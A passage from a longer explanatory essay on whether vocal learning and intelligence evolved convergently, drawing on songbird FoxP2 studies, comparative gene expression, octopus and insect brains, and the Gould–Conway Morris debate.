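Number neurons are hard to interpret partly because so many animals can judge number. Vocal learning, the ability to change one's sounds through experience, is much rarer. Many vocal learners have close relatives that lack the ability, so biologists can compare them to look for the changes in brains and genes that came with it. Vocal learning is also the best-documented case of birds and mammals separately evolving an ability using genes they both inherited from a common ancestor.

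### Learners and their non-learning relatives

Three groups of birds learn their sounds: parrots, hummingbirds and songbirds, which include crows. Among mammals, *Vocal learning–associated convergent evolution in mammalian proteins and regulatory elements* (Wirthlin, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) lists humans, bats, cetaceans (whales and dolphins) and pinnipeds (seals, sea lions and walruses) as vocal learners.

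A male zebra finch begins to memorise an adult's song about 25 days after hatching. At first he makes quiet, unclear sounds, like a baby babbling. After weeks of practice, he sings a close copy at about 90 days. Children also need to hear speech to learn it. Mètode's *Next Stop*, an article on the evolution of language, notes that children born deaf do not learn to speak as well as hearing children, whereas deaf mice call exactly as hearing mice do. Mice evidently don't learn their calls by imitation.

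Researchers use close relatives that don't learn their vocalizations as controls, such as swifts for hummingbirds, and suboscines, a large group that includes the American flycatchers, for songbirds. If a gene is unusually active in the vocal areas of learners but not in comparable areas of their relatives, it may be involved in learning. If it is just as active in the motor areas of a dove, it probably has more to do with movement in general.

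The division into learners and non-learners is not absolute. *FOXP2 variation in great ape populations* describes evidence that several primates modify their calls and that captive chimpanzees use new sounds to get attention. The number of times vocal learning evolved in birds is also uncertain. Songbirds and parrots are close relatives, so their common ancestor may have been a learner, and the suboscines may have lost the ability. But so many lineages of non-learners separate birds from humans that the two almost certainly evolved vocal learning independently.

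### The song circuit

Songbirds have a network of small brain areas for singing. *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization* describes its two pathways. In the one that produces the song, an area called HVC controls the timing and sends signals to another called RA. RA's output neurons act through the brainstem to control breathing and the syrinx, the bird's vocal organ.

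The other pathway lets a young bird learn its song and an adult adjust it. It runs from HVC to Area X, the part of the striatum where dopamine signals errors in song. From there it passes through the thalamus to LMAN and then to RA. LMAN seems to make a young bird's song more variable, which gives the bird different versions to choose from.

The table shows the human areas that researchers have compared with the main parts of the circuit.

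| Song area | Location | Main role | Proposed human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVC | Nidopallium | Timing of song | Laryngeal motor cortex |
| RA | Arcopallium | Commands to the syrinx and breathing muscles | Laryngeal motor cortex, especially its output neurons |
| Area X | Striatum | Learning and adjusting song | Part of the front of the striatum |
| LMAN | Nidopallium | Variation in song | Broca's area, which is important for speech |

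*Evolution of vocal learning and spoken language* (Jarvis, 2019) makes the comparison for Area X. Parrots and hummingbirds have similar circuits, though some areas are in different positions.

The laryngeal motor cortex is the part of the neocortex that controls the voice. In humans, some of its neurons connect directly to the motor neurons of the larynx, just as RA connects directly to those of the syrinx. Researchers have not reliably found such a connection in chimpanzees or mice.

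Wirthlin and colleagues looked for a direct connection between the motor cortex and the neurons that control the larynx in the Egyptian fruit bat, which can modify its calls. They injected one tracer into the bats' motor cortex and another into a muscle of the larynx. Of 77 labelled motor neurons in five bats, 61 had fibres from the cortex beside them, and 20 of these also had what looked like a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. In recordings from four bats, many neurons in this part of the cortex changed their activity when the bat called. A direct connection therefore seems to accompany vocal learning in at least one other mammal.

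The parts of the song circuit have different evolutionary histories. Area X is part of the striatum, which birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor. HVC and RA are part of the DVR, whereas the laryngeal motor cortex is part of the neocortex, which develops from a different embryonic region.

### FoxP2 and the copying of song

In 2001, geneticists traced a speech disorder in a British family to a mutation in *FOXP2*, a gene for a transcription factor. Biologists write the human gene in capitals and the bird gene as *FoxP2*. A grandmother passed the mutation to four of her five children, and ten of her 24 grandchildren inherited it. Affected members have trouble coordinating the tongue and mouth to speak, and some difficulty with grammar.

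The gene is active in similar parts of the songbird brain, and its activity in Area X rises while a zebra finch learns to sing. Haesler, Rochefort and colleagues (2007), in *Incomplete and Inaccurate Vocal Imitation after Knockdown of FoxP2*, tested whether the birds need it to learn song. They injected a virus into Area X of seven finches 23 days after hatching. The virus made cells produce a short RNA that interferes with *FoxP2*. The virus reached about a fifth of Area X, where it reduced the gene's RNA by about 70%. Seven control birds received a virus whose RNA matched no finch gene. From day 30, each young bird lived with an adult male as its tutor.

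At about 90 days, the treated birds sang poorer copies of their tutors' songs. Software scored how much of the tutor's song each bird reproduced. Among birds that learned from the same males, the controls averaged 82.6 and the treated birds 61.9. The treated birds left out some syllables and made others too long or too short. Four of the seven treated birds repeated syllables, and none of the controls did. The treated birds' syllables also varied more from one performance to the next, as words do in children with the speech disorder.

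The treated birds could have had trouble either learning the song or singing it. Haesler and colleagues favour a learning problem. At 65 days the treated birds already copied less accurately than the controls, although their singing was no more variable. They also sometimes copied one syllable but left out another that sounded much like it, so they could probably make the missing sounds. However, the researchers acknowledge that recordings of song cannot fully separate the two explanations. *Expression of FoxP2 in the basal ganglia regulates vocal motor sequences*, a later study of adult songbirds, links the gene to the order in which birds sing their syllables, so the gene probably also matters after learning is over.

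### FoxP2 as deep homology

Constance Scharff, who worked on the finch experiment, and Jana Petri argued in 2011 that *FoxP2* is a case of deep homology, like *Pax6* in eyes. In their view, speech and birdsong evolved separately, but both depend on *FoxP2* and the network of genes it regulates. This network adjusts the connections between the pallium and the basal ganglia when an animal uses its senses to learn a movement. *Next Stop*, from the same Berlin research group, adds that the network seems to interact with dopamine.

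The obvious objection is that *FoxP2* does many jobs in many animals. Biologists have found the gene in all 274 vertebrates they have checked. It helps to build the lungs, and mice without a working copy die a few weeks after birth. *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders* reports that it also helps to build the heart, and states that *FOXP2* is not a language gene. If only a limited set of transcription factors is available, the same one will sometimes be used in two vocal circuits by chance.

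But this assumes that birds and humans each recruited *FoxP2* for vocal learning, and they probably didn't need to. The gene is active in the main striatal neurons of vertebrates from lampreys to humans, so a lineage that began to use its striatum to learn sounds would have used *FoxP2* automatically.

Evidence from other animals suggests that the gene's role in learning is also inherited. *Impaired Synaptic Plasticity and Motor Learning in Mice with a Point Mutation* describes mice with one copy of a mutation like the British family's. They were slightly worse at learning rapid movements, and connections in part of their striatum did not weaken as they normally do. Flies have a single related gene, *FoxP*. *Drosophila FoxP Mutants Are Deficient in Operant Self-Learning* reports that flies with mutations in it have trouble learning from the results of their own actions. This evidence is less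 clear because researchers disagree about where in the fly brain the gene is active.

The evidence for an inherited function is therefore better for *FoxP2* than for *Pax6*. Cuttlefish embryos build a retina in which *Pax6* is inactive, whereas *FoxP2* is active in the relevant circuit in both birds and humans, and disrupting it impairs learned sounds in both. The objection is still right that *FoxP2* reveals little about vocal learning in particular, because mice use it to learn movements unrelated to sound.

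Changes in the gene itself probably don't explain speech either. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in only two of 714 amino acids. Geneticists once thought selection had recently spread the human version because it helped people speak, but Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, reports that a newer analysis of human genomes found no evidence of recent selection.

### Genes shared by song and speech areas

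In *Convergent transcriptional specializations in the brains of humans and song-learning birds* (2014), Andreas Pfenning and colleagues looked for similarities in many more genes. They used data from humans, all three groups of vocal-learning birds, and three non-learners (doves, quail and macaques). They identified genes that were unusually active or inactive in the birds' song areas and searched for similar patterns in the human brain. The motor areas for song best matched the laryngeal motor cortex, and Area X best matched parts of the striatum that humans use for speech.

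Duke Today (2014), a news site of the university where the researchers worked, puts the number of shared genes at just over 50. Whether that is a lot depends on how many genes would match by chance. If *a* out of *N* genes are unusual in a song area and *b* are unusual in a speech area, the expected number of chance matches is

*ab / N*

Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 genes are unusual in each area. Chance would produce 25 matches, and the gene's activity would have changed in the same direction in both species in only about half of them. Fifty matches in the same direction would then be about four times as many as expected. But the other 450 unusual genes in each area would have no match, so most of the genetic changes would still be different.

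Gedman, Biegler and colleagues (2022) later found more shared genes in *Convergent gene expression highlights shared vocal motor microcircuitry in songbirds and humans*. They sequenced RNA from the zebra finch's four main song areas and the surrounding tissue, and found about 350 genes with similar changes in expression in HVC, RA and the human laryngeal cortex. LMAN and Broca's area were less alike. The increase from 50 to 350 is probably due largely to differences in method, so neither number is a fixed measure of how similar birds and humans are.

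Some apparent specialisations for song are also found outside the song areas. In *Convergent Differential Regulation of Parvalbumin in the Brains of Vocal Learners*, Hara, Rivas and colleagues (2012) found that the gene for parvalbumin, a calcium-binding protein, was more active in the song motor areas of vocal-learning birds than in nearby areas. They did not see this difference in non-learners. But in *Molecular specializations of deep cortical layer analogs in songbirds*, Nevue, Lovell and colleagues (2020) found that in zebra finches, the song motor area RA shares parvalbumin and many other markers with a neighbouring area that helps control other movements.

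Fewer genes were specific to RA. They included *SLIT1*, which helps guide growing nerve fibres and shows similar changes in the human laryngeal motor cortex, and *KCNC1*, which encodes a channel that allows neurons to fire in rapid succession. Nevue and colleagues think their results support the theory that song areas evolved from older motor areas.

The objection that few genes are available is stronger here than for *FoxP2*. Singing and speaking both require precise timing, and only a few ion channels let a neuron fire fast enough. Two lineages that needed faster output neurons could easily have come to use the same gene independently. EarthSky quotes Erich Jarvis, who worked on the 2014 study, as suggesting that vocal learning circuits may be limited in the forms they can take.

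The limit could come from the task, if any system that learns sounds needs this kind of circuit. It could also come from the genes, if only the same few channels and guidance proteins were available in both birds and humans. Only a limit set by the task would support the attractor inference, and it is hard to distinguish the two by comparing animals that share those genes.

### The ancestry of song neurons

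Colquitt, Merullo and colleagues sequenced single cells from HVC and RA in zebra finches and Bengalese finches (*Cellular transcriptomics reveals evolutionary identities of songbird vocal circuits*, 2021). They found five types of excitatory neuron in HVC and three in RA, then compared them with neurons from mice and turtles.

All three RA types resembled the layer 5 neurons in the mouse neocortex that send fibres to the brainstem and other distant targets. The HVC types resembled neurons in several layers, both upper and deep, which fits Karten's hypothesis less well because it predicts a match with layers 2 and 3. The song neurons matched mouse neurons better by where they send their fibres than by layer.

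The song neurons resembled the ventral pallium in their transcription factors but the neocortex in their other genes, including those that carry out a neuron's functions. Mouse neurons showed no such split when compared with regions of the mouse pallium, so dividing the genes this way did not alone produce it. The song neurons also resembled neurons in the turtle's DVR more than those in its dorsal cortex.

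Song neurons probably descend from DVR neurons and came to use many of the same working genes as neocortical neurons. Some transcription factors typical of neocortical layers, such as *SATB1*, were also active in song neurons, which suggests that a ventral set of regulators had taken over parts of a genetic programme also found in the neocortex. As in chickens, the inhibitory neurons appeared to be homologous to those of mammals.

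This study covered only song areas, so it could not show which features were specific to song. In *Gene regulatory co-option drives birdsong neural circuit specialization*, Marquez, Lagousis and colleagues (2026) added LMAN and the areas next to HVC, RA and LMAN in Bengalese finches, and compared the neurons with those of chickens, which do not learn their calls. When they left out the genes that make song neurons unusual, each type of song neuron grouped with a type from a neighbouring area. Leaving out those genes was bound to make the neurons look more alike, so the chicken data are better evidence. The neighbouring neurons had good matches in the chicken, but the song neurons did not. Song neurons therefore seem to be modified versions of neurons that birds already had.

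Marquez and colleagues also found part of the genetic change. Two transcription factors, *MAFB* and *EMX2*, were active in RA's excitatory neurons but not in neighbouring excitatory neurons. *MAFB* is normally active in fast-firing inhibitory neurons, and *EMX2* in astrocytes, the cells that support neurons. RA neurons also fire unusually fast, so they may have gained this ability partly by switching on a programme that other cells already used.

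To test this, the researchers put the finch version of each gene into the forebrains of four-day-old chicken embryos, switched it on two days later and sequenced the cells the next day. In the chicken's excitatory neurons, each gene raised the activity of many of the genes that distinguish RA neurons from their neighbours. The effect was partial, and the experiment did not test whether the neurons fired faster or formed new connections. But it shows that chickens still have much of the machinery that these two genes control, even though they have no song circuit.

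The DNA that controls *MAFB* also appears to have changed. Some stretches near the gene are open in RA neurons but closed in the inhibitory neurons that normally use it. These stretches vary a lot among birds and mammals, while those that the inhibitory neurons use have changed little. The gene and many of its targets are therefore old, but the DNA that turns it on in song neurons is probably newer.

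### Vocal learning across mammals

If only a few genes could produce vocal learning, the same ones should have changed each time it evolved. Wirthlin and colleagues tested this in 215 species of mammals, including 26 vocal learners and 164 non-learners. They checked whether the proteins encoded by 16,209 genes had evolved faster or more slowly in the learners.

Two methods agreed on 200 genes, of which 126 had evolved more slowly in vocal learners and 74 faster. But most of the evidence for each gene came from only one or two of the four groups of learners. No gene had strong evidence in all four. Five had strong evidence in bats, cetaceans and pinnipeds, but not in humans. This is evidence against the idea that vocal learning depends on a small set of indispensable genes, at least as far as changes to proteins are concerned.

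Changes in how genes are controlled were more consistent. The researchers trained neural networks on DNA that was open in the motor cortex of fruit bats, mice, rats and macaques, then used them to predict which stretches would be open in 222 mammals. They found 50 likely enhancers whose predicted activity was associated with vocal learning. The predicted activity of 33 of them differed in at least three of the four groups of vocal learners. Many of the enhancers are normally active in layer 5 neurons with long fibres, the kind that could connect directly to the larynx.

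In 38 of the 50 enhancers, predicted activity was lower in vocal learners. Vocal learning may therefore have evolved partly by turning down enhancers that other mammals still use. If so, some of the changes needed were fairly simple modifications of enhancers that all mammals inherited.

These results are less direct than the finch experiments. For most species, nobody has measured the enhancers' activity in the brain. The groups of learners also share other traits. Bats and many cetaceans echolocate, cetaceans and pinnipeds live in the sea, and bats, cetaceans and humans have long lives. Wirthlin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 200 genes could be linked to these traits instead.

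### Parallel or convergent evolution

Songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds evolved vocal learning in parallel, unless songbirds and parrots inherited it from a common ancestor. All three groups began with nearly the same brain, developed similar circuits in the same divisions of the forebrain, and changed the activity of some of the same genes.

The comparison between birds and humans is less clear-cut. Both use the striatum, dopamine and *FoxP2* to learn sounds, and both inherited all three from their common ancestor. The learning part of the circuit is therefore also a case of parallel evolution. RA in songbirds and the laryngeal motor cortex in humans come from different embryonic regions, so the two areas are convergent. But some of the same inherited genes changed their activity in both, and both gained a direct connection to the motor neurons that control the voice.

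Parallel evolution better describes vocal learning as a whole, because the part that does the learning was largely in place before birds and mammals separated. The pallium's control of the voice is mostly what evolved separately. Vocal learning may have evolved as many as seven times in birds and mammals, but this shared inheritance makes it weaker support for the attractor inference. Its rarity weakens that support further, since most mammals and many birds never evolved it, even though they all have a striatum, dopamine neurons and a version of *FoxP2*.

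## Octopuses and insects as more distant comparisons

Birds and mammals inherited the same pallium, striatum and dopamine system, so comparing them cannot show what evolution would produce without those parts. Octopuses and insects are a stricter test of the attractor inference. Some of them learn in ways that resemble how birds and mammals learn, although their ancestors separated from ours before the first vertebrates appeared.

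### The nervous system of the common ancestor

Vertebrates, octopuses and insects are all bilaterians, animals whose bodies typically have matching left and right sides. Coombs and Trestman's *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* dates their last common ancestor to about 600 million years ago. That is almost twice the age of the first amniotes. One branch of its descendants led to the vertebrates. Another led to both the molluscs, including octopuses, and the arthropods, including insects, so octopuses are more closely related to insects than to birds or mammals.

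Biologists disagree about whether this ancestor had a brain. The evidence that it did comes mainly from embryos. Flies and mice divide up the developing nervous system with many of the same genes, active in the same order from front to back. Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, describe how mouse embryos without *Otx* activity develop no forebrain or midbrain, and how giving them the fly's version of the gene partly corrects this. Flies and mice also use the same signalling proteins to position the nerve cord, although it runs along the belly in flies and the back in mice. If animals with these genes always had brains, the common ancestor of flies and mice would have had one too.

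Acorn worms are a clear exception. These marine burrowers are more closely related to vertebrates than insects are, but they have no brain, only a net of neurons in the skin and two simple nerve cords. Yet the genes that mark a vertebrate's forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain are active in broad bands around the worm's skin, in almost the same order along its body. Hejnol and Lowe conclude that these genes are a poor guide to what an ancient nervous system looked like. However, Kerbl and Jékely (2023) report in *Hemichordates' diffuse "skin brain" shows unexpected complexity* that the worm's nerve net is more elaborate than biologists had thought, so the contrast with vertebrates is less stark than it once seemed.

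The same genes also arrange neurons in animals that are not bilaterians. In *The brain regulatory program predates central nervous system evolution*, Faltine-Gonzalez, Havrilak and Layden (2023) studied a sea anemone, which has a nerve net and no brain. When they reduced the activity of its version of *Six3*, a gene that marks the front of the brain in many bilaterians, markers of the neurons typical of the end opposite the mouth shrank or disappeared. They also tested an enhancer that is normally active at that end. It worked in about 65% of the animals when intact, but in only 13% after they deleted the sites where the *Six3* protein probably binds. These genes were evidently organising nervous systems before brains existed, so several lineages could have used them separately when their neurons became more concentrated.

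In *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains*, Schuster and Hirth (2023) looked for evidence more specific to brains by searching 31 animal genomes for three stretches of DNA that resemble enhancers active in the vertebrate midbrain region and a corresponding part of the fly brain. A match had to be at least 55 DNA letters long, with at least 60% of the letters identical. Only animals with brains had all three, and the acorn worm had none. Schuster and Hirth infer that the genetic network for midbrain circuits evolved once, before the vertebrate and insect lineages separated.

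The octopus fits this pattern poorly. It has two of the three sequences, which is no more than a sea urchin has, and sea urchins have no brain. Finding a similar sequence in octopus DNA also doesn't show that it controls a gene in the octopus's brain.

Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, set out both sides of the dispute. Centralised nervous systems may have evolved repeatedly from nerve nets using the same genes, or the ancestor may already have had a partly centralised system, which acorn worms and others lost. The evidence for the second view is that nerve nets differ greatly between groups, while many centralised systems have similar types of neuron in a similar order from the midline outwards. *The anti-neural role of BMP signaling* proposes a test in animals with diffuse nervous systems. If the genes behind that order shape the skin in general, the ancestor's nervous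 system was probably simple, but if they specifically control neurons, it was probably centralised.

Even if the last common ancestor of birds, mammals, octopuses and insects had a centralised nervous system, it would have lacked the brain structures that birds and mammals share. *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, reports a general consensus that the pallium, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum arose with the vertebrates.

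### The octopus brain

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. The brain surrounds the gullet, with a large optic lobe on each side, and a nerve cord runs down each arm. The brain's vertical lobe is important for learning and memory.

The octopus's relatives are good evidence that its brain evolved separately from ours. Coombs and Trestman point out that, of the eight classes of molluscs, only the cephalopods have complex brains. Snails, for example, have much simpler brains, in which the main clusters of neurons have not fused. If the first molluscs had had a brain like an octopus's, most of their descendants would have had to lose it.

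Stories of octopuses escaping from aquariums and unscrewing jars reveal little about how they do it. A 1992 experiment with the common octopus is more informative. Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to choose a red ball and others to choose a white one, while untrained octopuses watched. When the observers later faced the same choice alone, they consistently picked the ball they had seen the other octopus pick. This happened whichever ball the trained octopus chose, so an inborn preference for one of the balls cannot explain it. The observers also learned faster than the trained octopuses. But they may simply have become interested in the ball they saw another octopus attack, which is less demanding than imitation.

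In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested whether octopuses can guide an arm by sight. Each octopus had to reach one arm through a transparent maze to whichever of three compartments contained food. Part of the route was above the water, so the arm could not find the food by taste alone. Most of the octopuses learned to do it. Although an octopus's arms can control many of their own movements and most of its neurons are outside the brain, the brain evidently can use what the eyes see to direct an arm.

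### Abstract matching in honeybees

A honeybee has only about a million neurons. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a Y-shaped maze, where they saw a colour at the entrance and had to choose the arm with the same colour to get sugar water. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns they had not seen in training, and bees trained to match smells could also match colours. They had learned a rule about sameness that did not depend on particular colours or smells. Crows learn matching rules too, but the bees' success shows that this ability does not require a pallium or a large number of neurons.

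Bees may also have a mental map. *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2025) cites work by Menzel and Greggers in which bees displaced from their usual route took a new shortcut to a place they could not see. A map would explain this, but so might a combination of remembered directions and familiar landmarks.

### Mushroom bodies and the pallium

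Some biologists think even these distantly related brains inherited important parts from a common ancestor. Their evidence includes the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the brains of insects and some annelids (the group that includes earthworms and ragworms). In insects, mushroom bodies form memories that link smells and other signals with rewards, much as the pallium does in mammals.

In 2010, Raju Tomer and colleagues compared the developing mushroom bodies of a ragworm, *Platynereis dumerilii*, with the vertebrate pallium. To find out which genes were active in the same cells, they developed a way to align images of gene activity from different animals. The Node, a community site for developmental biologists, describes the resulting map as an average of the brains of 36 larvae, each 48 hours old. The mushroom bodies and the pallium developed in corresponding parts of this genetic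 map and contained neurons with similar combinations of active genes.

For example, *FoxG1* is active at the front of both brains. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems*, a review that favours a single origin, reports that a *Wnt* gene is active in both the mushroom bodies and the pallium, on either side of a central area where *Hedgehog* is active. In *Brainy worms evolution of the cerebral cortex*, an account from EMBL, the laboratory where he worked, Tomer says that the two structures "are too similar to be of independent origin".

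Acorn worms and sea anemones give reason for doubt because they use many of the same genes without building a brain. The University of Cambridge's recent *Potential breakthrough understanding vertebrate brain evolution* reports that the marine animal amphioxus reuses an ancient gene network to position its brain. In the planktonic larvae of other animals, that network forms a hormone-releasing organ. A matching gene map may therefore show only that two structures form in corresponding parts of the embryo. Tomer's evidence is stronger because it also includes combinations of genes within cells, but similar combinations can arise independently.

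The distribution of mushroom bodies among annelids is a further problem. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution*, a study of ribbon worms, notes that two major groups of annelids have no comparable structures, so mushroom bodies probably evolved within the annelids. It calls a claim of homology based on two such distant groups highly tentative. Ribbon worms also use several mushroom-body genes in other sensory organs, but in a different arrangement. However, insects and velvet worms have similar structures, which would be easier to explain if the common ancestor of annelids and arthropods had them.

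The functions of the ragworm's mushroom bodies are only partly known. *Whole-head recording of chemosensory activity in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* found that cells there responded to chemicals in the water, somewhat later than the main sense organs did, and suggests that the cells combine chemical signals. *Whole-body integration of gene expression and single-cell morphology* classifies the mushroom bodies as sense organs and reports that they also contain sensory cells that release signalling molecules, but it still confirms their genetic resemblance to the vertebrate forebrain. Comparing thousands of genes would test this resemblance better, and is possible because Witte, in a thesis at Heidelberg University, has sequenced the adult worm's mushroom-body neurons.

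If Tomer and colleagues are right, the ancestors of octopuses also had the neurons from which the pallium and mushroom bodies evolved. But *Lophotrochozoan neuroanatomy* notes that anatomists have found no mushroom bodies in cephalopod brains. Octopuses might have inherited some of the same cell types, but their learning centres seem to have evolved differently.

### The central complex and the basal ganglia

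A second claim of deep homology concerns the central complex, a group of connected structures in the middle of the insect brain. *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia* (Strausfeld and Hirth, 2013) argues that the central complex and the basal ganglia develop from corresponding parts of the embryonic forebrain under a shared genetic programme. In both, inhibitory neurons and dopamine help control which actions an animal performs.

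*Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* (Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) compares pathways in the fruit fly brain with the partly separate loops that run through the vertebrate basal ganglia. In the fly, signals about the surroundings enter a structure with 18 modules, nine on each side, each of which represents part of the space around the fly. The next structure combines signals from the left and right. A third, the ellipsoid body, probably weighs competing signals and passes the result to neurons that influence the motor centres.

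Experiments support the central complex's role in choosing actions. Venom that inhibits its neurons leaves an insect unable to start moving voluntarily. A cockroach whose brain has lost its connection to the nerve cord still walks when touched but can't change direction in response to something new. One group of neurons in the ellipsoid body helps flies learn the location of a cool spot in a chamber heated to 36°C.

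Strausfeld, Hirth and their colleagues think that so many resemblances are unlikely to be coincidence, but the resemblances are not independent of one another. Vertebrates and insects both inherited inhibitory neurons and genes for patterning the front of the embryo, so any two control centres that form there could share these features. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* also explains that inhibition is essential in theoretical models of choice. The review argues that even if the homology is real, insects and vertebrates have evolved separately for so long that their common mechanisms may reflect general requirements of decision-making.

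The age of the basal ganglia is also a problem for a single origin. If they first arose with the vertebrates, as the consensus holds, the common ancestor of vertebrates and insects cannot have had them. Both systems could have evolved from a simpler circuit in that ancestor, but there is little direct evidence of one. Hirth also co-wrote the 2015 comparison and the study of midbrain enhancers, so these works are not independent support for a single origin.

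### The dispute over convergence across phyla

Coombs and Trestman favour convergence. They started from the premise that complex brains and cognition evolved in only three lineages: vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods. They compared these with 14 other lineages, recording which of 35 traits of the body, senses, brain, movement and behaviour each lineage had.

Six of the traits distinguish the three lineages as a set, and Coombs and Trestman call them pivotal:

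- flexible limbs
- high-resolution eyes
- eyes that can move
- layered visual areas in the brain
- a sense of rotation in three dimensions
- fast movement

They argue that these traits made complex cognition possible. They cite an estimate that a high-resolution eye requires about a thousand times as much information processing as a low-resolution one. An animal that can move its eyes and handle objects also learns how its own actions change what it sees.

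This finding is partly a product of the method, because Coombs and Trestman chose their three lineages in advance and used only traits that all three have. It is more informative that none of the other 14 lineages has the full set. Annelids came closest, with all 11 of the traits they class as intermediate and four of the nine they class as advanced. But three lineages is a small sample, and the traits may have evolved together because they all suit fast, visually guided animals, whether or not they lead to intelligence.

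The article drew about 20 commentaries. Finke, Ponkshe, Segundo-Ortin and Raja objected that it judges cognition by human standards and neglects the environments animals live in. Others argued that it overvalues vision and central brains, and one group described behaviour resembling curiosity in a jellyfish. Björn Merker questioned the evidence that all three lineages have "unlimited associative learning", the ability to keep learning about new combinations of signals and actions.

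In their reply, Coombs and Trestman define complexity by the number of parts that work together, not by resemblance to humans. They say they included several other senses, but that none was unique to the three lineages. They accept that their learning categories are too broad and that many animals have not been tested enough. They still regard the three lineages as convergent, but suggest that shared gene networks may have made some combinations of traits easier to evolve, in which case even these cases are not fully independent.

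### Similarities in vision and differences in brain design

Maria Antonietta Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are limited ways to build an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. Outside the vertebrates, she said, "It's a wild west." The octopus supports her second point, since its brain has no pallium and most of its neurons are in its arms. But intelligent vertebrate brains may be similar simply because all vertebrates inherited a pallium and basal ganglia.

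The clearest similarities at this distance are in vision. In both flies and mice, signals from the photoreceptors split into one pathway for increases in light and another for decreases. Later neurons respond to movement in particular directions, and the two pathways then combine to signal motion in one of four directions. *Putting the "Biology" Back into "Neurobiology"* presents this as a conserved circuit design, but it could also have evolved separately in each lineage because both animals face the same task. In both the horseshoe crab's eye and the vertebrate retina, neighbouring cells inhibit one another, which sharpens edges. Vertebrates and cephalopods both have sensors that detect rotation and trigger eye movements to keep the image steady. Any fast-moving animal with sharp vision has to prevent blur, so this similarity probably reflects the physics of vision.

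Vertebrates, octopuses and insects also share neurons, many of the genes that organise them, and the ability to learn by association, but they differ much more in the structures that store memories and control behaviour. Octopuses are therefore better evidence than crows that flexible learning can evolve in a very different brain. They are weaker evidence that evolution tends towards ape-like intelligence, because few controlled experiments have tested them on the planning and social tasks that crows and apes do well on.

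## How much two related lineages can prove about evolution

The evidence from octopuses is limited, so the attractor inference still depends mainly on birds and mammals. Two lineages are a small sample, and these two are related. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what repeated evolution shows, especially when the lineages began with the same inherited parts.

### The dispute between Gould and Conway Morris

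In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought the result would be radically different, because small early events affect everything that follows. For example, he suggested that humans could not have evolved if *Pikaia*, a small Cambrian animal that resembled the earliest vertebrates, and its relatives had died out.

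Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at the University of Cambridge, made his name studying fossils from the same period but came to the opposite view. In the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, he says convergence is everywhere, so the outcomes of evolution are at least broadly predictable. He expects any Earth-like planet to evolve shark-like predators, pitcher plants and mushrooms. Times Higher Education's *Life* applies the same reasoning to minds. Dolphins and apes have similar intelligence and societies despite living in very different places, so the article concludes that something like a human was bound to evolve.

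Dolphins and apes are a poor test of this because both are mammals and inherited a neocortex in addition to everything birds and mammals share. *Paleobiologist Simon Conway Morris gives evidence for God from evolution* (2012), a critical reply on the blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that complex human intelligence has evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk. Even if ape-like intelligence evolved several times, that would not show that human intelligence was likely to follow.

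Gould and Conway Morris disagreed less than this suggests. Currie, in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, points out that Conway Morris thought the origin of life itself very unlikely. Gould accepted that physical laws limit the general forms of organisms, and that evolution sometimes repeats itself. In crustaceans, for example, the front walking legs have repeatedly evolved into feeding limbs through the same inherited developmental pathways. Gould attributed such parallel evolution to the animals' inherited body plan. With a different body plan, the feeding limbs might never have evolved.

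Conway Morris's long lists of traits that evolved repeatedly don't refute Gould on their own. Biologists also need to know why each trait evolved repeatedly and whether it would have done so from a different starting point.

### Which repetitions count

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, treat each lineage that evolves a trait as one run of an experiment. The runs have to be independent, and geographic separation alone does not ensure that. On several Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards separately evolved the same set of body forms, and some researchers have cited them as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal disagree because the lizards, though separated by sea, all began with very similar developmental systems, which may explain why they evolved in the same way. They use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases like this, where selection acts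 repeatedly on inherited developmental systems that could easily have been different.

Some researchers judge how strongly a repeated trait suggests that it would evolve again by how specific it is, how few inherited mechanisms its separate origins share, and how common the conditions for it are. They give less weight to the number of repetitions. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but this could only happen on a planet with ants. Insects and vertebrates both evolved ears with a vibrating membrane, using very different developmental mechanisms. Although this compares only two groups, it is better evidence that the trait would evolve again, because sound is common and there are few good ways to detect it.

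Crows and apes only partly meet these standards. Both solve problems flexibly, but that description is so vague that many different kinds of brain could fit it. Their basal ganglia are similar in much more specific ways, but birds and mammals inherited these structures from a common ancestor. The best evidence would be a specific similarity that evolved separately in each lineage, and the executive areas come closest.

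Powell and Mariscal think two origins can be independent despite a shared gene. They argue that the eye gene *Pax6*, for example, doesn't determine the particular arrangement of lens, cornea and retina that makes eyes similar. Powell's dissertation, *Reading the Book of Life*, separates such distant causes from closer ones using a test called screening-off. One cause screens off another if, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the result. If the genes that shape a lens fully account for its form, it doesn't matter which gene switched them on.

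The test is harder to pass for bird and mammal brains. A transcription factor that both groups use early in development might be as distant a cause as *Pax6*, but the basal ganglia are a much closer cause, because they take part in the learning that helps adult crows and apes solve problems.

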